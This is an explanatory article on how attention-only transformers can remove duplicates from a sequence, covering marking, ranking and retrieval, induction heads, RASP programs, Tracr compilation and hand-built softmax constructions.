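# How attention-only transformers learn multi-step algorithmic tasks such as deduplication

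## What does it take for a transformer to remove duplicates?

Deduplication means removing the repeated items from a sequence and keeping one copy of each. Usually the first copy stays and the remaining items keep their order, so "b a b c a d" becomes "b a c d". A programmer would write a loop that goes through the sequence, keeps a list of what has already appeared, and copies an item only if it is new. Instead of looping, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, processes all positions of the input at once in a fixed number of layers. Information about earlier items can reach a later position only through a mechanism called attention. Researchers who study how transformers carry out algorithms favor small tasks like this one because they can inspect every weight of a model that solves it.

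The difficulty lies in steps that depend on one another:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | b | c | a | d |
| First-occurrence mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A position's first-occurrence mark is 1 if its token has not appeared earlier and 0 if it has. Its rank is the number of first occurrences up to and including that position. A model can produce the third item of the answer, c, by copying the token at the position with mark 1 and rank 3. It needs the mark as well as the rank because position 5 also has rank 3. The ranks depend on the marks, and the retrieval depends on both.

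### Four tasks with similar names

Several different tasks are called "deduplicate" or "unique", and a result about one may not hold for another. The simplest is marking repeats, which means reporting for each position whether the token is new. For the running example, the answer is the row of marks, 1 1 0 1 0 1. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) includes a task of this sort in its collection of small transformers with known inner workings.

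To count distinct tokens, the model only has to output a single number, here 4. Order no longer matters, and the model has nothing to retrieve. In *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a public puzzle from the interpretability research group Bau Lab, entrants had to work out how a trained model counts the distinct tokens in sequences of ten tokens over an alphabet of ten symbols.

Finding tokens that occur only once is different from finding first occurrences. Every letter in the example has a first occurrence, but only c and d occur once, because b and a are repeated. If a model must output the earliest token that is still unique after each new letter, the correct answers are b, b, a, a, c, c. The answer b is correct only until the second b arrives, whereas a token marked as a first occurrence always keeps that mark.

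In the full task, the model writes out the deduplicated list, here "b a c d". *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) uses this task on random sequences of 5 to 12 tokens, each given after a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call the same task SET and use it as training data. They found that training models on a small amount of it before ordinary text or code improved later learning of both.

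*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) uses "Deduplicate" more narrowly, to mean removing only adjacent repeats, so "c b b c" becomes "c b c". Under that definition, "b a b c a d" would stay unchanged, and a model could do the task by comparing each token with its neighbour.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A token is one unit of input, here a letter. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Position 3 of the example can start out holding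 "b" and later hold both "b" and "repeat" in different directions of the same vector. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ for that position, and a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$ for each position $j$ it may draw on. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head adds the weighted average of the values, mapped back by a matrix $W_O$, to the residual stream:

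$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

(Implementations usually also divide the score by a constant, which can be absorbed into the model's weights.) Because of the exponential, a position whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the attention weight. A head can therefore put almost all its attention on a single position, or spread it evenly and take an average.

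The sums run only over positions up to $i$. This restriction, the causal mask, prevents a model from using later tokens while it learns to predict the next one. It doesn't interfere with marking first occurrences, which depends only on what came before. It matters more for finding the token that occurs once. Position 1 can't attend to the second b at position 3, so the model has to determine at a later position that b occurs more than once.

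Since the weights must sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing. At position 2, a head that searches for an earlier *a* finds none, but its weight must still go somewhere. Trained heads tend to put it on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a fixed marker that designers often place in front of the input. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) notes that this behaviour is commonly interpreted as an approximate "no-op", and cites a measurement on Meta's Llama-3 405B in which almost 80% of the attention fell on BOS.

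The causal mask makes the first position a natural attention sink, where heads can put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, no other token updates the first one through attention, while every later position can attend to it. Whether the sink requires a BOS token depends on training. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models that had always seen BOS in first position lost the sink when the researchers removed BOS at test time. Models trained without BOS used whichever token came first as the sink, but attended to it slightly less strongly.

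BOS is also useful for counting. An average alone loses the count, because four identical values have the same average as two. But if a head attends equally to BOS and to each of the $n$ first occurrences so far, the weight on BOS is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/5 at position 6 of the example. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) discusses this general kind of counting and finds instances as early as the first layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. A model can also count one symbol at a time. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, an analysis of the puzzle model, reports that one of the model's heads attends to the symbol b if b is present and to BOS if not, and that the difference between the two values raises the predicted count by one.

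The four matrices of a head enter the formula only as two products, which can be studied separately. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines the scores, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what an attended position contributes. To mark repeats, the QK circuit should give a high score to pairs of equal letters, while the OV circuit need only write a signal that a match exists. For the final retrieval, the QK circuit has to match ranks and check the repeat marks, and the OV circuit has to copy the letter.

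### Leaving out the MLPs

An attention-only transformer leaves out the MLP, the small feed-forward network that processes each position separately in every layer of an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues, who studied attention-only models of at most two layers, also ignored biases and layer normalization, a rescaling step. They regarded those omissions as superficial because both can mostly be folded into neighbouring weights. They made the more drastic change of dropping the MLPs so that they could study attention heads in isolation, since heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision networks. They also acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

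Without MLP layers, a transformer is linear once its attention weights are held fixed, so each logit is a sum of contributions along separate paths from input to output. In a one-layer model, every head reduces to two tables over pairs of tokens: a QK table for how strongly one token attends to another, and an OV table for how an attended token shifts the prediction. Elhage and colleagues interpret these as "skip-trigrams", patterns made of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. The split into two tables explains certain errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV table does not depend on the current token.

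With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each such table has about 2.5 billion entries. An algorithmic task needs far fewer tokens, so its tables are small enough for a person to read. The Bau Lab model has a vocabulary of 22 tokens (ten symbols, ten possible counts, BOS and a marker where the answer goes), so a full table has 484 entries. The model has two layers of four heads, vectors of length 32, and no MLPs, layer normalization or positional embeddings. Of its 9,600 parameters, 704 are in the embedding, 704 in the unembedding and 8,192 in the heads.

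Attention-only transformers are less realistic because they leave out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called their neglect of MLPs a major weakness of their work. Leaving out MLPs and layer normalization also makes algorithmic tasks harder, because the softmax is then the only nonlinear operation before the output. The attention weights therefore have to produce any sharp distinction, such as between new and repeated tokens.

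Researchers still use attention-only models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) trains a two-layer one on ordinary text, although it replaces softmax attention with a bilinear form that suits its mathematics. Attention also seems to hold much of what models learn from simple algorithms. Jiang and colleagues trained two-layer models with MLPs, each on a single kind of algorithmic data, and then transferred only the attention layers or only the MLPs to a new task. Transferring the attention layers helped most consistently, except with reversed addition. The new tasks were recall, arithmetic and sorting, so the result is only indirect evidence about how a model deduplicates.

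### Why a dependent step usually costs a layer

All heads in a layer read the same residual stream in parallel, so none can use another's result until the layer has added it to the stream. A step that relies on an earlier step therefore normally has to wait for the next layer. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example from language. To predict that crias are born among a *herd*, rather than a flock or a pack, a model must first retrieve that crias are llamas, then use that result to retrieve that llamas live in herds.

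The smallest well-understood case is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer attention-only models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. It relies on a previous-token head in layer 1, which copies each token into the position after it. In "b a b c a d", position 2 then holds both its own token, a, and the preceding token, b. At position 3, where the current token is b, the induction head in layer 2 compares this b with the stored previous tokens, finds the match at position 2, and copies a from there as its prediction. The next letter is actually c. Induction relies on patterns recurring, so its predictions are often wrong on random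 letters. If there is no match, the head attends to the start token.

One layer is not enough because the score for position 2 has to depend on the token at position 1, and a head computes its score only from the two positions it is comparing. An earlier head must first write information about the token at position 1 into position 2. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys; Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant composition in the model they studied was K-composition with a previous-token head, but a bug in their code had hidden some other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, and it shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

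Induction heads usually require two layers, but the number depends on the architecture. Olsson and colleagues modified the attention heads so that each key blends in the key of the preceding position, in a proportion learned during training. This gives each key information about the preceding position without a second layer. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, showed the marked improvement in using earlier context that normally appears only in models with two or more layers.

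A task can also need fewer steps than it seems to. In the sentence "When Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to", the right continuation is Ann, the name that has appeared only once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a symbolic version of this problem, and a model with one layer and two attention heads reached perfect accuracy.

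The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different route to induction, in which the earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Marking a repeat also requires the first step, finding an earlier copy of the token. Matching need not be exact. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a two-layer model spread its attention over full and partial matches of the recent context. The model was trained without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and its first layer was set up in advance to copy preceding tokens.

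Induction alone does not remove duplicates. Suppose a model has read "b a b c a d" and has written "b a" so far. The next item should be c. An induction head at the newly written a finds two earlier copies of a, one followed by b and one by d, and both are wrong. The model needs marks to skip the repeated b, and it must track how far along the answer it is. The straightforward plan uses three layers, one each for marks, ranks and retrieval.

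### Testing against a known algorithm

Researchers often study such mechanisms using ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input to see how the output changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all of the ability to learn from context appeared to come from induction heads.

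Deduplication suits such experiments because people know a correct algorithm and what each of its intermediate values should be. If a model uses first-occurrence marks, then switching the mark at position 3 from 0 to 1 should change its answer from "b a c d" to "b a b c d". The answer need not change this way in a model that uses another method. Because a trained model may run a different algorithm from the known one, it is hard to judge whether an interpretability method has identified the right one. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by training 86 transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance, including one that extracts unique tokens and one that removes consecutive duplicates. Most of these circuits began as programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*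 (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, extracting RASP programs from trained models.

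## How is deduplication written as a RASP program?

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, describes a transformer's computation as a short program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it to give transformers an abstract model, which recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time, already had in finite automata. A RASP programmer works with whole sequences rather than weights or vectors. The language leaves out what a transformer can't do, such as loops that run for as long as the input requires.

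### The operations and their transformer parts

A RASP variable holds one value per position. (Strictly, it is a function that yields such a sequence for any input, which Weiss and colleagues call an s-op.) Two of the built-in variables are `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions numbered from 0. They correspond to the token and position embeddings. A programmer builds new variables with four kinds of operation:

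| Operation | Result | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise, such as `indices + 1` | A new value at each position, computed from values at the same position | MLP |
| `select(keys, queries, ==)` | A table of true and false that fixes which positions each position reads from | QK circuit |
| `aggregate(selector, values)` | The average of the selected values, at each position | OV circuit and weighted average |
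| `selector_width(selector)` | The number of selected positions, at each position | One or two heads and an MLP |

`select` puts the key on the left of the comparison and the query on the right, so `select(indices, indices, <)` lets each position read from all earlier ones. `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` lets each position read from every position with the same token, including itself. `and`, `or` and `not` combine selectors.

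In RASP, the positions a selector picks share the attention weight equally, and the others get none. If a selector picks only one position, `aggregate` copies the value there unchanged, which is how a program moves a letter. If it picks no position, `aggregate` returns a default value that the programmer chooses.

An average doesn't preserve the number of selected positions, so `selector_width` always includes one particular position that holds a 1 while all others hold 0. The average is then 1 divided by the number of selected positions, and an element-wise operation inverts it. A BOS token is well suited to hold the 1 because it never needs counting, and one head is then enough. Without BOS, the token at index 0 holds the 1, and a second head checks whether that token belongs in the count. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025), a set of tutorial slides on RASP, develops the trick from the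 simpler problem of computing sequence length. The slides also mention that, when counting copies of a token, the token's first instance could hold the 1. That version would need first occurrences to be marked beforehand.

### Marks, ranks and retrieval: a worked illustration

The following program, a worked illustration, removes duplicates in the three steps of marking, ranking and retrieving:

```
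pos     = indices + 1;

earlier = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <);
first   = not (aggregate(earlier, 1, 0) > 0);

so_far  = select(first, True, ==) and select(indices, indices, <=);
rank    = selector_width(so_far);

source  = select(rank, pos, ==) and select(first, True, ==);
output  = aggregate(source, tokens, "_");
```

The variable `pos` only shifts the numbering so positions start at 1. The selector `earlier` selects previous positions with the same token. Aggregating the constant 1 over them, with 0 as the default, gives 1 where an earlier copy exists and 0 elsewhere. `first` swaps the 1s and 0s. Weiss and colleagues use the same construction in the helper function `has_prev`. The selector `so_far` selects all first occurrences up to and including the current position, and its width is the rank. Finally, `source` connects output position *k* to the first occurrence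 whose rank is *k*, and `aggregate` copies the letter.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | b | a | b | c | a | d |
| Earlier copy at position | – | – | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| `first` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `rank` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| `source` selects position | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | – | – |
| `output` | b | a | c | d | _ | _ |

A RASP program returns as many values as it receives, so blanks fill the last two places. Without the condition on `first` in `source`, output 2 would be the average of an a and a b, which is not a letter.

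Weiss and colleagues find the number of layers by tracing each variable back to the inputs. Every aggregation is an attention head, and it must sit in a later layer than everything it depends on. `first` depends only on tokens and positions, so its head can go in layer 1. The head for `rank` uses `first` in its selector, so it goes in layer 2, and the head for `output` uses `rank` in its selector, so it goes in layer 3. The element-wise steps, such as `not` and the inversion inside `selector_width`, fit into the MLPs between these heads, which an attention-only transformer lacks.

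Rush and Weiss (2023), in a blog post also called *Thinking Like Transformers*, give a program whose ending is almost the same. Their `slide` function replaces each "<" in a sequence with the nearest symbol to its right that isn't "<". It keeps a running count of the other symbols, then for each "<" retrieves the non-"<" symbol whose count is one higher. This takes two layers. Deduplication needs a third because, unlike checking for "<", checking whether a letter is new requires attending to other positions.

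Three layers are enough for this program, but a shallower program may exist. Suppose the alphabet has only the four letters a to d. Four heads in layer 1 could each check whether one particular letter has appeared so far, and the sum of their outputs would be the rank. With a fifth head for the marks, retrieval could take place in layer 2. This saves a layer but needs one head per letter, so it only works for small, fixed alphabets. The Bau Lab model has a head that does one of these four checks, whether b is present.

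The program also needs to read from later positions, since output 3 copies a letter from position 4. RASP allows this by default, but a causal mask blocks it. A causal model can still use the same plan if it writes its answer after the input, behind a marker such as "|". At the marker it retrieves the letter with rank 1, at the next position the letter with rank 2, and so on. The letters of the answer do not change the count, because each has already appeared in the input and gets mark 0. The marker is new and has rank 5, so the model retrieves it after d and can treat it as a signal to stop.

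### Writing one letter at a time: a worked illustration

Language models generate text in a loop, predicting one token, appending it to the input, and running again on the longer sequence. According to the tutorial slides, the model still returns one value per position, but the loop lets the output differ in length from the original input. RASP-L, the variant of RASP in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), fits this setting because its `select` is causal by default.

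In such a loop the model can attend to the letters it has already written, so the rule for deduplication can be simpler. At each step, the model writes the earliest input letter not yet in the answer. The next program illustrates this rule. It assumes that the input always fills positions 1 to 6 and the marker is always at position 7, so position alone separates the input from the answer.

```
pos     = indices + 1;

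written = aggregate(select(pos, 7, >), tokens);

unused  = select(pos, 7, <) and select(tokens, written, not in);
choice  = select_best(unused, score(pos, -1));
next    = aggregate(choice, tokens, "end");
```

The prediction comes from the last position each time:

| Written so far | Input positions still unused | Next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | b |
| b | 2, 4, 5, 6 | a |
| b a | 4, 6 | c |
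| b a c | 6 | d |
| b a c d | none | end |

Only two steps of the program depend on each other. The model collects the letters it has already written, then chooses an input letter that is not among them. It chooses the earlier copy of b, and writing b rules out both copies, so no step has to mark first occurrences. The model doesn't need to compute ranks either, because the answer written so far shows how far it has come. Two attention layers can therefore carry out the program, although the model has to run them again for every letter. If the input length varied, the model would first have to locate the marker, which would add a third dependent step.

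The program goes beyond ordinary RASP in two ways. First, `written` has to be a mixture of letters, such as half b and half a, and ordinary RASP can't average letters. Second, ordinary RASP has no basic operation for selecting the earliest position. Rush and Weiss find the first position of a given token by computing a minimum, which takes two layers, one to count how many candidates come before each position and one to fetch the candidate with a count of zero. The program avoids this by using `score` and `select_best`, which Weiss and colleagues describe in an appendix as a theoretical addition to RASP that reflects what softmax attention can do. `select_best` keeps the selected position with the highest score, and `score(pos, -1)` gives the earliest position the highest score.

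Later variants of RASP include similar operations. In B-RASP, all variables are true or false, and attention can pick out the leftmost match directly (*Unique Hard Attention*, 2025). D-RASP, which Huang and colleagues use to describe trained models, averages tokens as values. It also adds selectors together, so one head can combine a score for the token with a score for the position, as the next-letter rule requires.

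Both programs give the same answers on correct inputs, but a researcher could tell them apart by changing the start of the answer. Suppose the model has read "b a b c a d" and someone replaces the first two letters of its answer with "b c". A model following the next-letter rule continues with a, the earliest letter missing from the answer. A model following the rank program writes the third distinct letter of the input, so it writes c again.

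### Histograms and the predicted size of a transformer

Weiss and colleagues did not test plain deduplication, but several of their tasks share its steps. Their histogram program counts how often each token occurs:

```
hist = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==));
```

The result for "b a b c a d" is 2 2 2 1 2 1. The program needs one layer, with one head if there is a BOS token and two heads if there isn't.

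The double histogram counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. For "a b b c" the answer is 2 1 1 2, because a and c both occur once and only b occurs twice. The program needs first-occurrence marks so that each distinct token counts once:

```
same_count = select(hist, hist, ==) and select(first, True, ==);
hist2      = selector_width(same_count);
```

Since `hist` and `first` do not depend on each other, two heads can compute them side by side in layer 1. The final count uses both, so it goes in layer 2.

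The task most similar to deduplication is one Weiss and colleagues call most-freq. The model returns each distinct token once, ordered from most to least frequent with ties in their original order, and fills the remaining positions with BOS tokens. For "b a b c a d", the letters in the output are b a c d, the same as for deduplication. The program marks repeats and counts frequencies in layer 1. In layer 2 it computes each token's new position, placing all repeats after the first occurrences, and in layer 3 it moves the tokens there. Apart from its use of frequencies, the program follows the same steps of marking, ranking and retrieving.

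Weiss and colleagues then trained transformers of the predicted sizes, and smaller ones, on sequences of up to 100 tokens. These were ordinary transformers with MLPs and no causal mask. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for five of the tasks. For the last column, they doubled both the embedding size and the number of heads, so each head kept the same number of dimensions.

| Task | Predicted layers and heads per layer | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
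|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-freq | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Sort | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Histogram without BOS | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Reverse | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |

The predicted size was enough for nearly every task. It also seems close to the minimum for reversal and the double histogram, since accuracy collapses with one layer fewer. Extra heads recover some of the lost accuracy on the double histogram, so depth and width can partly substitute for each other. Sorting is the exception, since one layer does almost as well as two. Weiss and colleagues found fairly uniform attention in the one-layer models and concluded that these models exploit the small alphabet. A head that attends equally to all positions can measure how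 often each letter occurs, and the model can use those counts to compute which letter belongs at each position. This shortcut resembles the version of deduplication that uses one head per letter.

The most-freq scores overstate how well the models perform the task. Sequences of up to 100 tokens drawn from 26 letters contain many repeats, so on average about three fifths of a correct answer is padding. If the accuracy counts every position equally, a model that scores 84.0% and gets all the padding right gets about two fifths of the letters wrong. At the full predicted size, about one letter in six would be wrong. The gap between two layers and three is therefore larger than the scores suggest, but even with three layers the model did not reliably learn the task from examples alone.

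Models that reached the right answers did not always follow the program. Attention patterns closely matched the program for the histogram with BOS. For reversal, the head in layer 2 matched, but the head in layer 1 put more weight on the last position instead of attending evenly. The attention patterns of the best models for the double histogram and most-freq did not match their programs.

To check that transformers could follow those programs, Weiss and colleagues used attention supervision, which adds a penalty to the training loss for every difference between a head's attention and the pattern the program prescribes. Separate models trained this way reached 99.9% accuracy on the double histogram, 99.0% on sorting and 99.9% on most-freq, with attention close to the prescribed patterns. Suitable weights for programs of this kind therefore exist, and gradient descent can find them when the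 intermediate steps are supervised. These results don't establish whether it would find them without that supervision. The supervised models also trained for 250 epochs instead of 100, so the supervision may not account for all of the improvement on most-freq.

*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) shows that the histogram task can need fewer heads than RASP predicts. It constructs one-layer, one-head models that count perfectly without a BOS token, a case where RASP calls for two heads. Some of these models omit the softmax, so the attention weights need not sum to 1 and the attention output can preserve totals. Others keep the softmax and add an MLP with at least one hidden unit per letter of the alphabet, which can extract each letter's share separately. In the paper's experiments with softmax attention and no BOS token, models came close to perfect accuracy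 only when the MLP was that large. An attention-only model has no MLP and so cannot use the second method, which makes a BOS token more useful.

### From program to weights with Tracr

Weiss and colleagues compile a program only as far as a layout of heads and layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that also produces the weights. The compiler first represents the program as a graph with one node per operation. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the alphabet and maximum length are fixed. The list may include values that never occur. In the running example, the list for the rank might extend to 6, although four letters never give a rank above 4.

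Next, Tracr translates each node separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, or as a piecewise approximation if the values are numbers. A `select` and its `aggregate` become the QK and OV circuits of an attention head. Tracr then assigns these blocks to layers, using rules of thumb that respect the dependencies but sometimes produce more layers than necessary. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable. Finally, Tracr splits the QK and OV circuits into query, key, value and output matrices and fills in the weights of a standard transformer without layer normalization.

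Softmax can closely imitate a selector in these heads. Tracr gives a selected pair of positions a score of 1, an unselected pair 0 and the BOS token ½, then multiplies all scores by 100. BOS therefore gets almost no weight if the head selects any position, and nearly all the weight if it selects none. For `selector_width`, BOS gets a score of 1 and shares the weight equally with the selected positions. An MLP then converts the weight on BOS into a count. At position 6 of the example, that weight is 1/5, so the count is 1 ÷ (1/5) − 1 = 4.

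Tracr does not allow `and` between selectors that compare different variables, so it would not accept the rank program as written. Adding the two selectors' scores works for a single `and`, because pairs that meet both conditions score 2, all others score at most 1, and BOS can be set to 1½. Adding scores fails for `or`, because pairs that meet both conditions take attention away from pairs that meet only one. Lindner and colleagues left such combinations out because they could not nest them freely, and they suggest merging variables instead. For `earlier`, an MLP would first combine token and position into one variable with 4 × 6 = 24 possible values, which a single selector could then compare. A Tracr model always starts with an attention layer, so that layer would do nothing before the first MLP merged the variables, and the compiled program would have four attention layers. For `source`,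 it is easier to set the rank of every repeat to 0 so that repeats never match an output position.

Compiled models are easier to interpret than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. No two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks are thought to use superposition, packing more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions. RASP's attention is also all or nothing, and its programs return definite symbols, while a language model raises and lowers the probabilities of many possible tokens. Success on a compiled model is therefore only a minimum test of an interpretability method, as Lindner and colleagues warn.

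Researchers tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the compression matrix. A model that computes the share of x's so far went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting model also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but even this limited training moved it away from its program. Its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those of the original model (1 would mean the same direction). The compiler had stored each token's target position as one of several separate symbols, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

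Current language models also don't meet some of Tracr's assumptions. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), Tracr relies on MLPs with bias terms, absolute positions and a residual stream without normalization. Sah designed circuits that work without these and inserted them into two existing language models, in extra dimensions added to the residual stream. Without further training, the modified models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy on six-digit arithmetic.

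## Can attention heads carry out the steps without any other layers?

Softmax attention heads and a BOS token can mark first occurrences and count them without any MLP. Retrieval is harder because the count reaches the last step as a single number, and an attention score that depends linearly on one number can't pick out a value in the middle of the range. A model can solve this with extra heads, or it can avoid ranks by always writing the earliest letter still missing from its answer. The constructions below use causal attention without layer normalization and place BOS at position 0, before "b a b c a d".

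### Marking and counting with a BOS token

To mark first occurrences, a head attends equally to BOS and to every copy of the current letter so far, including the one at the current position. Suppose it gives BOS and these copies a score of $\beta$ and all other letters a score of 0. If the letter at position $i$ has now occurred $c$ times, the weight on BOS is

$$A_{i,\text{BOS}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{(1+c)\,e^{\beta} + (i-c)} = \frac{1}{1+c+(i-c)\,e^{-\beta}}$$

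For large $\beta$ the last term is nearly zero, leaving approximately $1/(1+c)$. This is 1/2 at a letter's first occurrence, 1/3 at its second and less at any later one. The QK circuit can produce these scores if the letters' embeddings are orthogonal and the key of BOS matches every letter. The OV circuit gives BOS a value of 1 and every letter a value of 0, so the head writes the attention weight on BOS into the residual stream.

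The RASP program needed an element-wise step to produce clean marks of 1 and 0. Here, marks of 1/2 for first occurrences and 1/3 for second copies are good enough, because the next softmax can widen the gap. The counting head, in layer 2, should attend equally to BOS and all first occurrences and ignore repeats. It can read the mark $m_j$ at each position and assign the score $\lambda(m_j - \tfrac12)$, so first occurrences score 0 and second copies score $-\lambda/6$. With $\lambda = 60$, a second copy scores −10 and gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of a first occurrence. BOS can attend only to itself in layer 1, so its mark is 1 and its score would be +30. A term in the key that responds to the BOS embedding can subtract this 30.

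If $r$ is the rank, the counting head puts a weight of $1/(1+r)$ on BOS:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | b | c | a | d |
| Weight on BOS, marking head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Weight on BOS, counting head | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Small errors grow from one layer to the next. With $\beta = 5$, the five other letters before d take a little of the attention weight, so d gets a mark of 0.492 instead of 0.5. The counting head multiplies this shortfall by 60, so d scores −0.5 and counts as only 0.61 of a letter. With $\beta = 10$, d counts as 0.997 of a letter.

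A more common way to count is by averaging. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, notes that constructions often store a count $C$ at position $i$ as $C/i$, which a head computes by attending equally to everything up to $i$. This works well for comparing two counts at the same position. It works less well for deduplication, because a rank of 3 would appear as 3/4 at position 4 and as 3/5 at position 5, whereas the counting head's weight on BOS depends only on the rank.

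### Why a middle rank is hard to retrieve

The retrieval head has to find the first occurrence with a given rank. Write $u_j = 1/(1+r_j)$ for the number that the counting head left at position $j$. If the key depends on this number alone, then for any one query the score has the form

$$s_j = \alpha\,u_j + \gamma$$

Because $\gamma$ is the same for every $j$, it does not affect the softmax. The query can set $\alpha$, but a positive $\alpha$ gives the lowest rank the highest score, a negative $\alpha$ gives the highest rank the highest score, and $\alpha = 0$ gives all ranks the same score. To write the third letter, the model needs c, which has $u = 1/4$. This lies between 1/3 for a and 1/5 for d, so either a or d outscores c whenever $\alpha$ is not zero.

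The score needs a second number that is a curved function of the first. Yang and Watson's cookbook describes a version for looking up positions that also works for ranks. If the key holds both $r$ and $r^2$, a query for rank $k$ can form the score $2kr - r^2$. This equals $k^2 - (r-k)^2$, so it peaks at $r = k$. For $k = 3$, ranks 1 to 4 score 5, 8, 9 and 8. An MLP could compute $r$ and $r^2$ from $u$.

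A second counting head can supply the curve without an MLP. Let it work like the first, but raise the score of BOS by $\ln 2$, so that BOS counts as two letters and gets a weight of $v = 2/(2+r)$. (*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* uses BOS for a related purpose. There it adds pseudo-counts that keep the predicted probabilities from becoming too extreme.) The retrieval head can then combine the two weights:

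| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 1/(1+r)$ | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| $v = 2/(2+r)$ | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| $v - 1.25u$ | 0.0417 | 0.0833 | 0.0875 | 0.0833 |

Rank 3 now has the highest score. For rank 2, the query would use 1.1 instead of 1.25. Adding $60(m_j - \tfrac12)$ to the score rules out the repeat at position 5. Three attention layers, with two heads in the middle layer, can therefore carry out all the marking, ranking and retrieving.

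This requires very large weights. Rank 3 leads by only 1/240, so the head must multiply the combined score by 2,400 to get a lead of 10. In general, the lead is $2/\big((r+1)^2(r+2)(r+3)\big)$, which shrinks with the fourth power of the rank. At rank 25, the multiplier would have to be about 2.6 million.

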